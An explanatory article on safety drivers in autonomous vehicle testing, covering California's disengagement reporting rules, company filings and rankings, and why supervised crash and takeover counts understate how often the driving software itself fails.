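# Safety drivers and disengagement reports in autonomous vehicle testing

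## How autonomous vehicles are tested with a human backup

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck or bus that can drive itself for at least part of a trip. Companies that develop these vehicles test them in simulation and on closed tracks, but eventually they have to test on public roads, where they usually begin with a trained safety driver in the driver's seat. The safety driver lets the software drive and takes over when something goes wrong. Companies with testing permits covered more than 9 million miles on California's public roads in the 12 months through November 2025, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). In 2014 the state began requiring these companies to report how often a human had to step in, but it dropped the requirement in new rules in April 2026.

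### What an automated driving system does

An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that do the driving. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's current testing rules, defines an ADS as a system that can perform the whole "dynamic driving task" for a sustained period. That task includes steering, accelerating, braking, detecting and responding to whatever is around the vehicle, planning maneuvers and signaling. It does not include choosing the destination.

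Almost no automated driving system (ADS) can drive everywhere. Developers design each one for particular roads, speeds, weather and times of day, which together form its operational design domain. A robotaxi's domain might be the surface streets of one city, in any weather short of heavy fog. Developers don't claim that an ADS can drive outside its domain.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) reserves the term "automated driving system" (ADS) for Levels 3 to 5. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout for the public, explains that up to Level 2 the human is still driving and must supervise constantly, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel. At Level 3 the human may stop driving but must take over when the system requests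 it. The system never makes that request at Level 4, which works only in the conditions it was designed for, or at Level 5, which works everywhere.

A test vehicle fits awkwardly into this scheme. The developer is usually aiming for Level 4, but the person in the driver's seat has to supervise as constantly as the owner of a Level 2 car. *Analysis of Autopilot Disengagements Occurring During Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2018) argued that the first vehicles tested in California belonged at Level 2, since their drivers had to take control at once, without the comfortable transition that Level 3 is supposed to allow. California instead treats a vehicle as autonomous if the company building it aims to reach Level 3 or higher, even if someone is supervising it. The state's annual figures therefore left out any testing of systems below Level 3, regardless of mileage.

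Safety drivers also differ from customers who use driver assistance. A safety driver is at work in a prototype, largely to find its failures, while a customer has bought a finished product, has probably had no training, and is mostly trying to get somewhere.

A driverless robotaxi has an empty driver's seat or no driver's seat at all. When the ADS cannot continue, it has to bring the vehicle to a stable stop by itself (a "minimal risk condition" in the standard). People may still help from a distance, as remote assistants or remote drivers. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or a revised goal, for instance that it may go around a parked delivery van, while the ADS keeps driving. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the vehicle in real time. Remote driving can also involve a safety driver. *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) examines trips in Las Vegas in which a person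 in the car could override the remote driver by pressing a pedal or moving the steering wheel.

### The safety driver's shift

California requires a safety driver to have held a license for three years, with no more than one violation point, and to have had no drunk-driving conviction in the past ten years. The company testing the vehicle must provide training that includes driving with an experienced instructor and practice in recovering from hazardous situations.

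The fullest public description of what happens during a safety driver's shift comes from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2019), an industry group. It published its recommendations the year after an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. The recommendations are voluntary, so they describe what the industry considered good practice and may not match what any given company does.

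At the start of a shift, the crew walk around the car and check the tires, the lights and the sensors, which should be clean and firmly mounted. A manager briefs them on the route, the weather, the known limitations of the ADS and any software changes since their last drive. These changes matter because an update can alter how the car behaves at a junction the driver knows.

Once the ADS is driving, the safety driver must anticipate failures and control the vehicle if one occurs. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 rules, says the driver monitors the road and the other people on it, whether the vehicle steers and brakes as it should, and how the ADS is handling the situation. Drivers keep their hands on or near the wheel and their feet within reach of the pedals so that they can take control immediately. The AVSC advises companies to install a monitoring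 system that sounds a warning when the driver's eyes, head or hands drift, or at least to review recordings afterwards. It also says drivers should not use phones, eat or wear earbuds, and should talk only about the safe operation of the car.

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) suggests a 15-minute break after every two hours of automated driving. It concedes that no definitive research exists on how long a safety driver can work, and it points companies to the limits for pilots, truckers and train crews, whose jobs are rather different.

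The AVSC recommends at least two people in the car during early testing. Brad Templeton's *Safety Drivers for Robocars* (2018) traces this practice to Google, which took it from teams in the DARPA Grand Challenge, the US military research agency's series of driverless races. One person sits behind the wheel and watches the road. The other, sometimes called the software operator, mostly watches a screen that displays what the ADS is doing, and can cover for a few seconds while the driver shifts in the seat or looks away. Templeton adds that people with company are less bored.

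After the trip, the crew report to the engineers. They log software faults, odd situations the car had not encountered before, and every unplanned intervention and its outcome. These notes provide much of the trip's value.

### How control passes to the human

A disengagement is a switch from automated to human driving. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) avoids the word because people use it loosely, sometimes for turning the system off before a coffee break. California's old reporting rule covered only disengagements that followed a detected failure or were needed for safety.

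Lv and colleagues used the first reports that companies filed with the state, in January 2016, to classify disengagements by whether the system or the driver notices the problem. In a passive disengagement, the system detects a failure and hands control to the driver. In one example from Nissan's report, the driver had to take the wheel because the car's localization failed, meaning that the software could no longer work out where the car was. In an active disengagement, the driver takes over even though the system has flagged no problem. Google reported a case in which the driver did so after the car moved uncomfortably close to a parked one.

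Passive disengagements depend on the system's ability to diagnose its own errors, and it cannot diagnose some of the worst ones. Software that fails to detect a bus, for example, will usually not raise an alarm about it. Researchers at the Technical University of Munich encountered an extreme case in September 2025, when they tested a Volkswagen van with open-source driving software on a 9.9-kilometer suburban route. In *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) reported 30 disengagements in 236 kilometers, or one about every 8 kilometers. They classed all of them as active because the system could not detect when it was operating outside its limits.

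Those 30 events were a mixed bag. Twice the connection between the software and the vehicle dropped out in the middle of a steering maneuver, and the van nearly hit the edge of the road. In five cases it had stopped safely but could not find a way forward, and a remote operator sorted things out. And in six, the researchers went through the logs afterwards and found no fault at all; the safety driver had simply been more cautious than necessary. A bare count of 30 gives each of these the same weight. (The van was a research prototype, and commercial systems do far better, so the rate itself is no guide to the industry.)

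The split between active and passive takeovers varies considerably. Most of the disengagements in Google's first report were passive, but by the last quarter of 2015 the two rates were nearly equal, with one passive disengagement per 5,749 miles and one active per 6,878. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (Zhang et al., 2021) used a language-processing program to analyze companies' written descriptions of disengagements and found that test drivers had initiated more than 80% of them. The paper attributes this to drivers disliking a maneuver or not trusting the car enough to wait and see. If that is right, a large share of the recorded disengagements reflect human judgment at least as much as software failure.

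### California's three permits

California lets companies remove the human in stages. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) describes three, in order: testing under the constant supervision of a safety driver, testing with nobody at the wheel but with remote supervision, and commercial operation. The state tabulates the supervised miles from the first stage separately from the driverless miles from the second.

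For the first stage, a company needs a drivered testing permit. To get one, it must already have tested the vehicle under controlled conditions that resemble those the vehicle is intended to drive in, and must show that it could pay $5 million in damages. The company may carry members of the public but may not charge them.

Before applying for a driverless testing permit, the maker of an ordinary passenger vehicle must complete 50,000 automated miles with safety drivers across the domain where it wants to test without them. A heavy-truck maker must complete 500,000 miles, of which up to 400,000 can come from other states. The company must certify that the automated driving system meets the description of Level 4 or 5 and that staff can monitor the vehicle over a communication link at all times. It must also keep its permit for testing with safety drivers valid.

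The last stage is deployment, which the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as operation on public roads outside a testing program. To reach it, a company must test for another 50,000 miles without a driver, or another 500,000 for trucks. A company whose product will always need a person in the driver's seat, such as a Level 3 car, can move directly from supervised testing to deployment. At every stage, the applicant must also describe its safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk. Robotaxi companies then need a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission before they can carry passengers as a business.

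Few companies advance beyond testing with a safety driver. In early 2025, 31 companies held permits for this kind of testing, six for driverless testing and three for deployment, according to Movemnt's *Autonomous vehicles logged 4 million test miles on California roads in 2024*.

Regulators deciding on these permits need evidence of how well the software is doing, and crashes are too rare to supply much of it. By Templeton's rough figures, an ordinary driver has a police-reported accident about once in 500,000 miles, ten times the distance California requires before driverless testing. Takeovers are much more common. Google's first report listed 341 disengagements over 424,331 automated miles, a distance in which an ordinary driver would expect less than one police-reported accident. According to Chen and Shladover, the state wanted to learn how often various problems made it impossible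 for the ADS to complete the driving task, and it treated takeovers as a stand-in for safety data that did not yet exist. The DMV said the reports were meant to give insight into each company's operations and were not designed for comparing companies.

Safety drivers make testing safer, but they also change what it measures. When a safety driver brakes to prevent a possible crash, nobody can observe whether the software would have crashed or might have stopped or swerved in time. Templeton treats the car and its crew as one system, which seems the right way to judge whether testing endangers the public, since a mediocre ADS with an alert crew may be no more dangerous than an ordinary driver. But a robotaxi company eventually wants to remove the crew, and its supervised record measures the car and crew together. The crash count omits every error that a person caught in time, and the takeover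 count includes some cases in which the software had made no error. Both counts also depend on how closely the driver was watching, and Templeton expects drivers to grow more complacent as the car improves.

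## How a takeover becomes a reported number

In December 2015, the driver of a Google test car took over on a California street because of the weather. A year later, just as Google's self-driving project became Waymo, the event appeared as one line in the company's *Disengagement Report* (2016). The line gives the month, the labels "Street" and "Safe Operation," and the explanation "Disengage for weather conditions during testing." Readers cannot tell from this whether it was raining or foggy, what the car was doing, or how close it came to hitting anything. Waymo's cars switched out of automated driving many thousands of times that year, but the company reported only 124 of those occasions to the state.

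### From the driver's note to the company's decision

A takeover is first recorded in the car. Waymo's software saved the circumstances leading up to it and flagged them for review, and the driver added comments. Nvidia, the chipmaker, used a touchscreen survey, and *Developing IncidentUI* (Mehta, Chkhaidze and Wang, 2020) describes rebuilding it as a tablet app. After a disengagement, the survey asked the co-pilot to give the reason and rate how uncomfortable the ride had been, both lengthwise and sideways. The co-pilot could also press a green button on the dashboard to log an unexpected maneuver.

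Some of the most useful notes aren't about takeovers. According to *Mutual Benefit* (Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues, 2024), safety drivers also log when a car detects objects that aren't there, loses track of its position or doesn't move when the light turns green, because such errors can point to more serious bugs. California's rule didn't require companies to report any of these errors.

The company then had to decide whether the takeover was reportable. The definition came from section 227.50 of the state's rules, the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*. For a vehicle with a safety driver, it covered a switch out of automated driving in two cases:

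- when a failure of the autonomous technology came to light
- when the safe operation of the vehicle required the driver to disengage and "take immediate manual control"

For driverless vehicles, California's definition of a disengagement covered any deactivation of the automated mode needed for the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public. The DMV chose this wording because it didn't want companies to report "each common or routine disengagement." Waymo has used the word in both this narrow sense and a broader one. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) defines a disengagement as any event in which the automated mode switches off, and notes in a footnote that California's definition is narrower.

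As Goedicke and colleagues point out, the rule left "immediate" and "safe operation" undefined. "Required" is also hard to apply, because the company must judge what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. Waymo's drivers took over whenever they had any doubt, and sometimes just to make the ride smoother, so a takeover did not by itself show that one was required. The company replayed these events in a simulator, with thousands of slight variations in the vehicles' timing, speed and angle. *Autonomous Vehicles: Disengagements, Accidents and Reaction Times* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016) describes the results in Google's first filing, which reported 69 takeovers initiated by drivers. In simulation, 13 of them would have ended in a collision, and Google considered the other 56 critical to safety for other reasons, such as a misread traffic light or a failure to yield to a pedestrian.

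Brad Templeton, in Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019), lists what replaying a takeover might reveal. The driver may have been nervous about nothing, or another motorist may have caused the problem. The car may have been about to do something undesirable but harmless, or something dangerous that would have had no consequences this time, such as drifting out of its lane with nobody alongside. Or it may have been about to hit something. Section 227.50 did not specify at what point on this scale "safe operation" required a takeover, so two companies could set different thresholds and both comply. The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) notes that companies might differ on whether to report a takeover if a simulation showed that the car would have coped.

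Companies had similar latitude over failures that the system itself detected. Waymo set the thresholds for these, and its cars handed back control on many occasions that the company did not class as failures. In its 2016 filing, Waymo reported that its disengagement rate had fallen by 75%, from 0.80 to 0.20 per thousand miles. Nearly all of the drop came from system-detected failures, which fell from 0.64 to 0.07, while safety-related takeovers by drivers fell only from 0.16 to 0.13. More reliable hardware and software may well explain the drop in detected failures, but a reader who saw only the 75% figure would have greatly overestimated the decline in safety-related takeovers by drivers.

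### The filing and the league table

By January 1 each year, every permit holder had to file a report on the 12 months to the end of November. (A company's first report could cover a longer period.) For each disengagement, the state wanted to know:

- whether the vehicle was capable of operating without a driver, and whether it had one at the time
- the kind of road, from interstate to parking facility
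- who initiated the disengagement: the technology, the safety driver, a remote operator or a passenger
- what caused it, including any weather, road surface, traffic, construction, emergency or collision that played a part, in enough detail for a non-technical person to understand

The company also listed how many automated miles each vehicle had driven each month.

The explanations were often useless. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, the 2021 study that used a language-processing program on the filings, quotes Uber's explanation of one 2018 takeover as "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion", which could describe almost any takeover. The researchers dropped Apple's and Uber's entries because they were so repetitive. Goedicke and colleagues complain that many of Waymo's descriptions amount to an "unwanted" movement that was "undesirable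 under the circumstances." *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) reports that the filings from 2017 to 2021 were also very repetitive, and that in many cases the event could not be reconstructed from the text.

Every winter, journalists divided each company's miles by its disengagements and ranked the results. Crowe (2021), in *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, put Waymo first for 2020 with 29,945 miles per disengagement, Cruise (General Motors' robotaxi company) second with 28,520, and the Chinese company AutoX "a distant third" with 20,367. AutoX's figure came from two reported disengagements in 40,734 miles. Toyota was near the bottom, with 1,215 disengagements in 2,875 miles.

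A gap that wide surely reflects some difference in the software. But Toyota's count may also be high partly because the company reports nearly everything, and the table doesn't show how much each factor contributed. Rates in the first filings also differed widely. Government Technology's *Self Driving Cars in California Handed Control to Human Drivers* lists 967 disengagements in 1,337 miles for Mercedes-Benz, a rate about 900 times Google's.

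A count of zero is also hard to interpret. Cruise reported no disengagements in 583,624 miles with safety drivers in 2023, and California suspended its permits that October. The Robot Report could not say why Cruise, AutoX and Mercedes-Benz had all reported zero disengagements that year, and cautioned that this didn't necessarily mean none had occurred.

### What stayed out of the count

Besides routine handovers, the California DMV's statistics excluded driving on private roads, driving in other states, simulation, and anything done under a deployment permit. As a company moved from testing to commercial service, its miles were therefore no longer counted, nor were any problems that occurred on them.

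Companies could also move their testing to other states. Claims Journal (2018) reported that Waymo almost halved its automated driving on California's roads in 2017 while it expanded in Texas, Washington and Arizona. Claims Journal (2020) described Arizona and Florida as hubs for testing, in part because they had no disclosure requirements.

The exclusion of systems below Level 3 mainly benefited Tesla, which held a California testing permit for years and hardly appears in the data:

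- For the first reporting period, Tesla reported no disengagements and gave no mileage.
- For 2016, it reported 182 disengagements in 550 miles. IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* found that nearly all of them had happened in four cars over one long weekend in October, possibly during the filming of a promotional video.
- For 2017 and 2018, it reported no autonomous miles. According to The Verge's report on the 2018 filings, Tesla said that it tested its technology by collecting data from customers' cars.
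- For 2019, it reported a single 12-mile trip around its headquarters in Palo Alto, with no disengagements.
- For 2020, it again reported no testing. Crowe explains that its "Full Self-Driving" system counted as Level 2 driver assistance, so California required no data on it.

During much of this time, Tesla was telling the public that it would soon sell a fully self-driving car. The classification may have been correct, since customers had to supervise the system, but it left almost nothing in the public record about one of the best-known automation programs in the world.

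### The last full year

For the last full reporting year, which ended in November 2025, the California DMV announced 9 million test miles but did not divide them into supervised and driverless miles. Its announcement for the year before, *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025), listed 3,945,171 miles with a safety driver and 552,895 without. In 2023, the totals were 5,801,069 miles with a safety driver and 3,267,792 without.

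Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* tallied the filings of Waymo, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, and Nuro, which began with delivery vehicles and now supplies the driving system for a planned Uber robotaxi. Consumer Watchdog is a campaign group and was fighting an Uber ballot measure at the time. The last column below, calculated from the group's figures, gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate behind each count.

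| Company and year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo, 2025 | 3,346,708 | 174 | 19,234 | 16,600–22,400 |
| Zoox, 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 39,300–99,300 |
| Nuro, 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 570–735 |
| Nuro, 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 | 1,690–2,500 |

Consumer Watchdog doesn't specify whether these are supervised miles only, but they probably are. The three companies' 2025 miles add up to about 4.7 million, barely half of the state total. The rest is too large to have come from the smaller companies, but driverless miles would explain it.

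The number of miles per disengagement depends on whether driverless miles are counted. In 2023, Waymo drove 3,669,962 miles with safety drivers and reported 212 disengagements, or one every 17,311 miles. Including its 1,188,928 driverless miles, with the same 212 disengagements, would have raised the figure to about 22,900 miles without any change in how the cars drove.

The ranges in the table treat disengagements as a Poisson process, the standard model for events that happen independently at a steady average rate. The count then varies from year to year by roughly its square root. For Nuro's 244 disengagements, that is about 16. A 95% range extends about twice that in each direction, so the count is compatible with an underlying average of about 213 to 275. Dividing 157,561 miles by these two numbers gives one disengagement every 570 to 740 miles, close to the more exact range in the table.

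Rates calculated from only a few disengagements are much less informative. AutoX ranked third in 2020 based on two disengagements, which would fit a true rate anywhere from one every 5,600 miles to one every 168,000 miles.

Chance cannot explain the drop in Nuro's miles per disengagement from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025. At its 2024 rate, the company would have had about 77 disengagements over its 2025 mileage, but it had 244. The rate per mile roughly tripled, with a 95% range of 2.5 to 4 times under the Poisson model. The true uncertainty is wider because one software bug or bad junction can produce dozens of disengagements (Tesla's weekend in 2016 is an extreme case), but it would have to be far wider to account for a tripling.

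Something changed at Nuro, but the figures don't show what. The software may have become worse. The company may also have put it in a new vehicle with different sensors, moved testing to busier streets, told its drivers to take over sooner, or begun to classify more takeovers as safety-related. Consumer Watchdog blamed the technology and called the results "unsuccessful." It also noted in its press release that Nuro was preparing a new robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid for San Francisco. That would mean a new vehicle, a new use and probably harder roads, which could explain the change, though the release doesn't establish that the test miles were driven for that project.

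Waymo reported 21 disengagements in 2020 and 292 in 2021, and its miles per disengagement fell from 29,945 to about 7,900. The company attributed the increase to introducing a new vehicle, according to The Verge's report on the 2021 filings. That explanation was convenient for Waymo, but later events fit it fairly well. In 2021 the company had not yet begun driverless testing in California, and in 2023 it drove more than a million test miles there with nobody at the wheel.

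Waymo's supervised cars averaged 17,311 miles per disengagement in 2023 and 19,234 in 2025, both well below the 2020 figure. The decline is more likely to come from how Waymo uses its safety drivers than from worse software, since in 2020 it had not yet driven any driverless test miles in the state. Once a company can cover familiar streets without a safety driver, it may send its safety drivers out with the newest vehicles and software, or to places that are new to the system. If so, progress in removing the driver can make the supervised record look worse.

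### What researchers found in the filings

The filings were the only large public collection of takeovers, and researchers studied them closely. The researchers' results are now mostly of historical interest because they describe vehicles from roughly 2014 to 2020.

The studies disagreed even about who usually initiates a disengagement. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (Song, Chitturi and Noyce, 2021) summarizes several of the earlier ones. Banerjee and colleagues (2018) found that drivers initiated about half of Waymo's disengagements from 2014 to 2016. In a much larger sample, Boggs and colleagues (2020) attributed only 25% to humans, whereas the language-processing study put the drivers' share above 80%. The results differed partly because many companies didn't clearly distinguish driver-initiated from system-initiated disengagements before 2018, so researchers' findings depended on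 which records they kept and how they sorted them. Later filings were clearer but still varied by company. For 2023, Waymo attributed 191 disengagements to drivers and 21 to the system, while Apple attributed 2,391 to drivers and 803 to the system.

Most of the stated causes were faults in the automated driving system. Boggs and colleagues traced 89% of disengagements to these: 35% to planning, 26% to hardware or software, 21% to perception and 7% to control. But the DMV provided no standard list of causes, and the categories were elastic. Waymo's largest category in 2016 was "software discrepancy," with 51 of its 124 disengagements. For 2019, *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* counted 61 of Waymo's 110 as problems of perception, but this included failures to predict what other road users would do, which Waymo had listed separately in 2016.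 A comparison of causes across years or companies may therefore be picking up changes in labeling. (One company, Nullmax, gave its cause as "too big rain," which is at least clear.)

Until 2017, companies also had to report how long the driver took to take control after the system alerted them. Dixit and colleagues found an average of 0.83 seconds for Google and 0.84 for Mercedes-Benz, and Waymo reported 0.90 for the following year. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 37 feet in 0.83 seconds.

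These times apply only to takeovers in which the system raised an alarm. When the driver had to notice the problem unaided, there was no clear moment from which to measure the response. The averages also include some slow responses. At Mercedes-Benz, the standard deviation was 0.90 seconds, larger than the average. Because response times can't be negative, this implies that some drivers took several times as long as others.

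Dixit and colleagues also found that drivers initiated more disengagements per mile in months when the system initiated more (correlation 0.73). They concluded that drivers who had seen the system fail trusted it less and took over sooner. That may be right, but harder roads or a buggy software release would also increase both rates in the same month.

Disengagements seldom led to crashes. Favarò and colleagues (2018) found one crash for every 178 disengagements in the filings from 2014 to 2017, and Banerjee and colleagues put the share at 0.8%. Song and colleagues examined 168 crashes in which the car had been driving itself at some point beforehand. A disengagement preceded 24% of these crashes, and in about two-thirds of those cases the collision followed immediately. Some takeovers therefore came too late to prevent a collision, but since the study looked only at crashes, it doesn't show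 that takeovers are dangerous.

### The argument over the metric

The companies that led the rankings were among the metric's harshest critics. Waymo said in 2020 that the metric gave no "relevant insights" into what its system could do and didn't distinguish its performance from that of other companies. A year later, Waymo added that no single year's rate could predict real-world performance because its testing involved different vehicles, software, environments and objectives. Kyle Vogt, the founder of Cruise, called it "a myth" that disengagements give a meaningful signal about readiness for commercial service, and suggested that regulators would learn more from large volumes of raw video.

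Chris Urmson, who led Google's project before he ran a rival developer, Aurora, told Claims Journal that when a company or the public judges progress by the disengagement rate, it creates an "odd incentive" because drivers feel pressure and start to wonder whether they should step in. This seems the most serious of the objections, because a driver who hesitates puts other people at risk, while testing on empty suburban roads or reporting as little as possible only makes the number misleading. It isn't known how often drivers hesitated for this reason, if they did at all. Waymo said in its 2016 filing that it aimed to gather data safely, not to minimize disengagements, and that its drivers erred on the side of caution.

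Companies were less critical of disengagement figures when their own looked good. In January 2020, Cruise's Kyle Vogt wrote that the reports were "woefully inadequate" for most purposes other than the DMV's. In February 2021, Cruise announced on its blog that it had averaged "only one reportable disengagement per 28,520 miles" and had reported none in the last three months of 2020, which it presented as a tenfold improvement.

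Claims Journal called the reports a selective snapshot but also the only standardized measure of the technology available to the public in the United States. They were only partly standardized, since each company decided so much for itself, but every permit holder had to answer the same questions on a public website. Without the filings, nobody outside Nuro would have known that its disengagement rate had tripled. Jim McPherson, a lawyer who specializes in autonomous vehicles, accepted some of the companies' objections but found others "disingenuous," because the companies weren't adequately explaining the circumstances of each disengagement, which the rule had always required them to do.

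Goedicke and colleagues go further and argue that companies owe the public this information. People who share the road with test vehicles bear a risk they never agreed to, and detailed disclosure would partly compensate them by letting other developers learn from each failure without repeating it. The researchers propose that, within a week or two of every disengagement, companies release enough data for a competitor to reconstruct the event and check its own software against it.

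Their proposal would address much of the companies' complaint, since regulators and researchers could examine each takeover instead of ranking the totals. But companies regard such data as a competitive asset, and Goedicke and colleagues suspect that even the limited publicity in California encouraged vague reporting. They suggest that companies might be more candid with a smaller audience, as in Massachusetts, which asks companies to share what they learn in testing with a state working group, though the descriptions of takeovers that companies have filed there are just as vague.

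## How supervision hides the software's own failure rate

When a safety driver is in the car, the automated driving system causes a crash only if the software does something that would lead to one and the driver fails to correct it in time. In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) treat the car and the safety driver as one system. Its failure rate includes the software's own failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that the driver doesn't correct.

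Let f be the hazardous failure rate, the number of times per mile the ADS does something that would cause a crash if nobody stepped in. Let s be the miss rate, the share of those failures that the safety driver does not correct in time. The ADS causes about f × s crashes per mile with safety drivers and f without them.

The better safety drivers are at catching the software's failures, the more the supervised fleet's crash rate understates how often the software would crash alone. If drivers miss a fraction s of hazardous failures, removing them multiplies the crash rate by 1/s. The software alone will crash 20 times as often as the supervised fleet did if drivers miss one hazardous failure in 20, and 1,000 times as often if they miss one in 1,000.

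Templeton writes in *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* that the safety driver system "is working very well," because the prototypes make mistakes and yet accidents in California are extremely rare. If the drivers deserve the credit, they kept most of the software's mistakes from becoming crashes, so the lack of crashes was weak evidence about how often the software failed.

### Two fleets with the same crash record

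In a hypothetical comparison, Fleet A has poor software and superb safety drivers, while Fleet B has much better software but drivers who miss one hazardous failure in ten.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazardous failure rate (f) | 1 in 1,000 miles | 1 in 100,000 miles |
| Miss rate (s) | 0.1% | 10% |
| Crashes with safety drivers (f × s) | 1 in 1,000,000 miles | 1 in 1,000,000 miles |
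| Crashes without safety drivers (f) | 1 in 1,000 miles | 1 in 100,000 miles |

Templeton roughly estimates that the ordinary driver has one police-reported accident every 500,000 miles. Under supervision, both fleets crash half as often as that driver. Without supervision, Fleet B would crash five times as often as that driver, and Fleet A 500 times as often.

More supervised miles would not help tell the fleets apart. After a billion miles, each would have had about 1,000 crashes, enough to determine f × s to within about 6%. But f could still be almost anything, because the crash rate depends only on the product of f and s.

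Driver-assistance systems that customers supervise raise the same problem. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) discusses Tesla's conclusion that its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is about seven times safer than an average driver, but objects that the average includes many older cars with no safety technology. Even a perfectly matched comparison would measure the software together with the owner who is watching it. Suppose the figure of seven is right and every collision was the software's fault. The software alone would then crash about 14 times as often as the average driver if owners catch 99% of its hazardous failures, or about 1.4 times as often if they catch 90%, and Tesla's comparison is compatible with either rate.

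### What the disengagement rate adds

Adding takeovers to crashes would give the total number of hazardous failures if drivers took over only to correct such failures. Fleet A's drivers would correct a hazardous failure about once every 1,000 miles, and Fleet B's about once every 111,000 miles.

But drivers also take over when the car would have been fine. Let p be the rate of these precautionary takeovers. The disengagement rate is then

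f(1 − s) + p

where f(1 − s) is the rate of hazardous failures that the driver corrects. Here are two more hypothetical cars, each driven for a million miles:

| Per million miles | Car C | Car D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazardous failures | 100 | 10 |
| Missed by the driver, causing a crash | 1 | 1 |
| Corrected by the driver | 99 | 9 |
| Precautionary takeovers | 1 | 91 |
| Total disengagements | 100 | 100 |

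Car C and Car D both average 10,000 miles per disengagement, and each has crashed once. Without a safety driver, Car C would crash ten times as often as Car D.

The crash and takeover totals put limits on f. Every hazardous failure ends in either a crash or a takeover, so there can't be fewer failures than crashes or more failures than crashes and takeovers combined. For these two cars, f is between 1 and 101 hazardous failures per million miles. The upper limit holds only if the count includes every takeover. California's filings left out takeovers that a company judged unnecessary for safety, so each company had in effect already subtracted its own estimate of p.

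Real figures leave a similarly wide range. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report on safety arguments for Britain's defense research laboratory, cite a leading company's rate of 76 disengagements per million miles in California in 2019. They set it beside an estimate of 4.7 crashes per million miles for cars across the United States in 2018. How the software alone would have compared depends on how many of the 76 takeovers prevented a crash (assuming that the drivers missed very little):

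- If 6% did, the software alone would have crashed about as often as the average American car.
- If 20% did, it would have crashed about three times as often. This is roughly the share of driver takeovers that ended in a collision when Google replayed its first batch in simulation.
- If all of them did, it would have crashed 16 times as often.

A less attentive driver can also make the disengagement rate look better. Suppose Car D's drivers get bored, so they miss half of the hazardous failures instead of a tenth and make 45 precautionary takeovers per million miles instead of 91. Disengagements fall from 100 to 50, and the company can report 20,000 miles per disengagement, twice the previous figure, even though crashes rise from one to five. Most of the apparent improvement comes from the drop in precautionary takeovers, since the extra misses alone would reduce disengagements only from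 100 to 96.

Bloomfield and colleagues describe a milder version of this, in which the rate falls even though the system hasn't changed, because drivers have come to trust it.

Handovers that the car initiates are hard to place in the formula because the same fault can count as hazardous in one car and harmless in another. When a prototype detects a fault and returns control to the driver, the handover belongs in p if the car had a reliable way of stopping safely without a driver, and in f(1 − s) if it would have kept driving despite the fault.

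### Needless takeovers and unnoticed dangers

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use terms from medical testing to describe errors in disengagement data in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. A false positive is a takeover without a real danger, which may happen because the driver doubts that the car can handle an unfamiliar traffic pattern or because the ride is uncomfortable. A false negative is a danger that neither the car nor the driver recognized and that ended well by luck. Zhao and colleagues conclude that treating the disengagement rate as an indicator of safety is wrong and potentially dangerous, partly because it encourages companies to improve the rate instead of safety.

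False positives can make up a large part of the count. In the Munich field test, Seegert and colleagues assigned each of their 30 takeovers to one of five classes:

- critical safety failures, in which an accident was highly probable without the takeover
- precautionary takeovers, in which the van was misbehaving but would probably have recovered
- traffic violations with no immediate danger
- deadlocks, in which the van had stopped safely and couldn't plan a way to continue
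- false positives, in which the van was driving safely and legally

Their account of the causes makes it possible to estimate how many takeovers could have prevented a crash. Six were false positives, and eight were deadlocks, mostly behind vehicles parked in the lane. In three, the software had misread a red light, which the researchers classed as a violation. The other 13 could have prevented a crash. In eight of these, the software lost track of an object it had been following. Once, it lost a bus directly ahead and began to accelerate into it. Two involved traffic hidden from view, two involved a loss of steering control, and one involved a position estimate that had drifted by about 2 meters on the highway.

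Some of those 13 situations would probably have resolved themselves, so the van had at most one corrected hazardous failure every 18 kilometers, compared with one disengagement every 8. The sorting depends on one annotator's reading of the logs, which the researchers acknowledge is subjective.

In five of the six false positives, the van was approaching an object it had detected, but the driver apparently doubted that it had. Seegert and colleagues recommend showing drivers more clearly how confident the system is. If that worked perfectly, the disengagement rate would fall by a fifth without any change in how the van drove.

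Pressing drivers to make fewer needless takeovers would be riskier. In the model, the hesitation Urmson worried about reduces p but tends to increase s. Templeton wants companies to tell their drivers to "disengage if anything seems at all scary" and doesn't want regulators to penalize caution.

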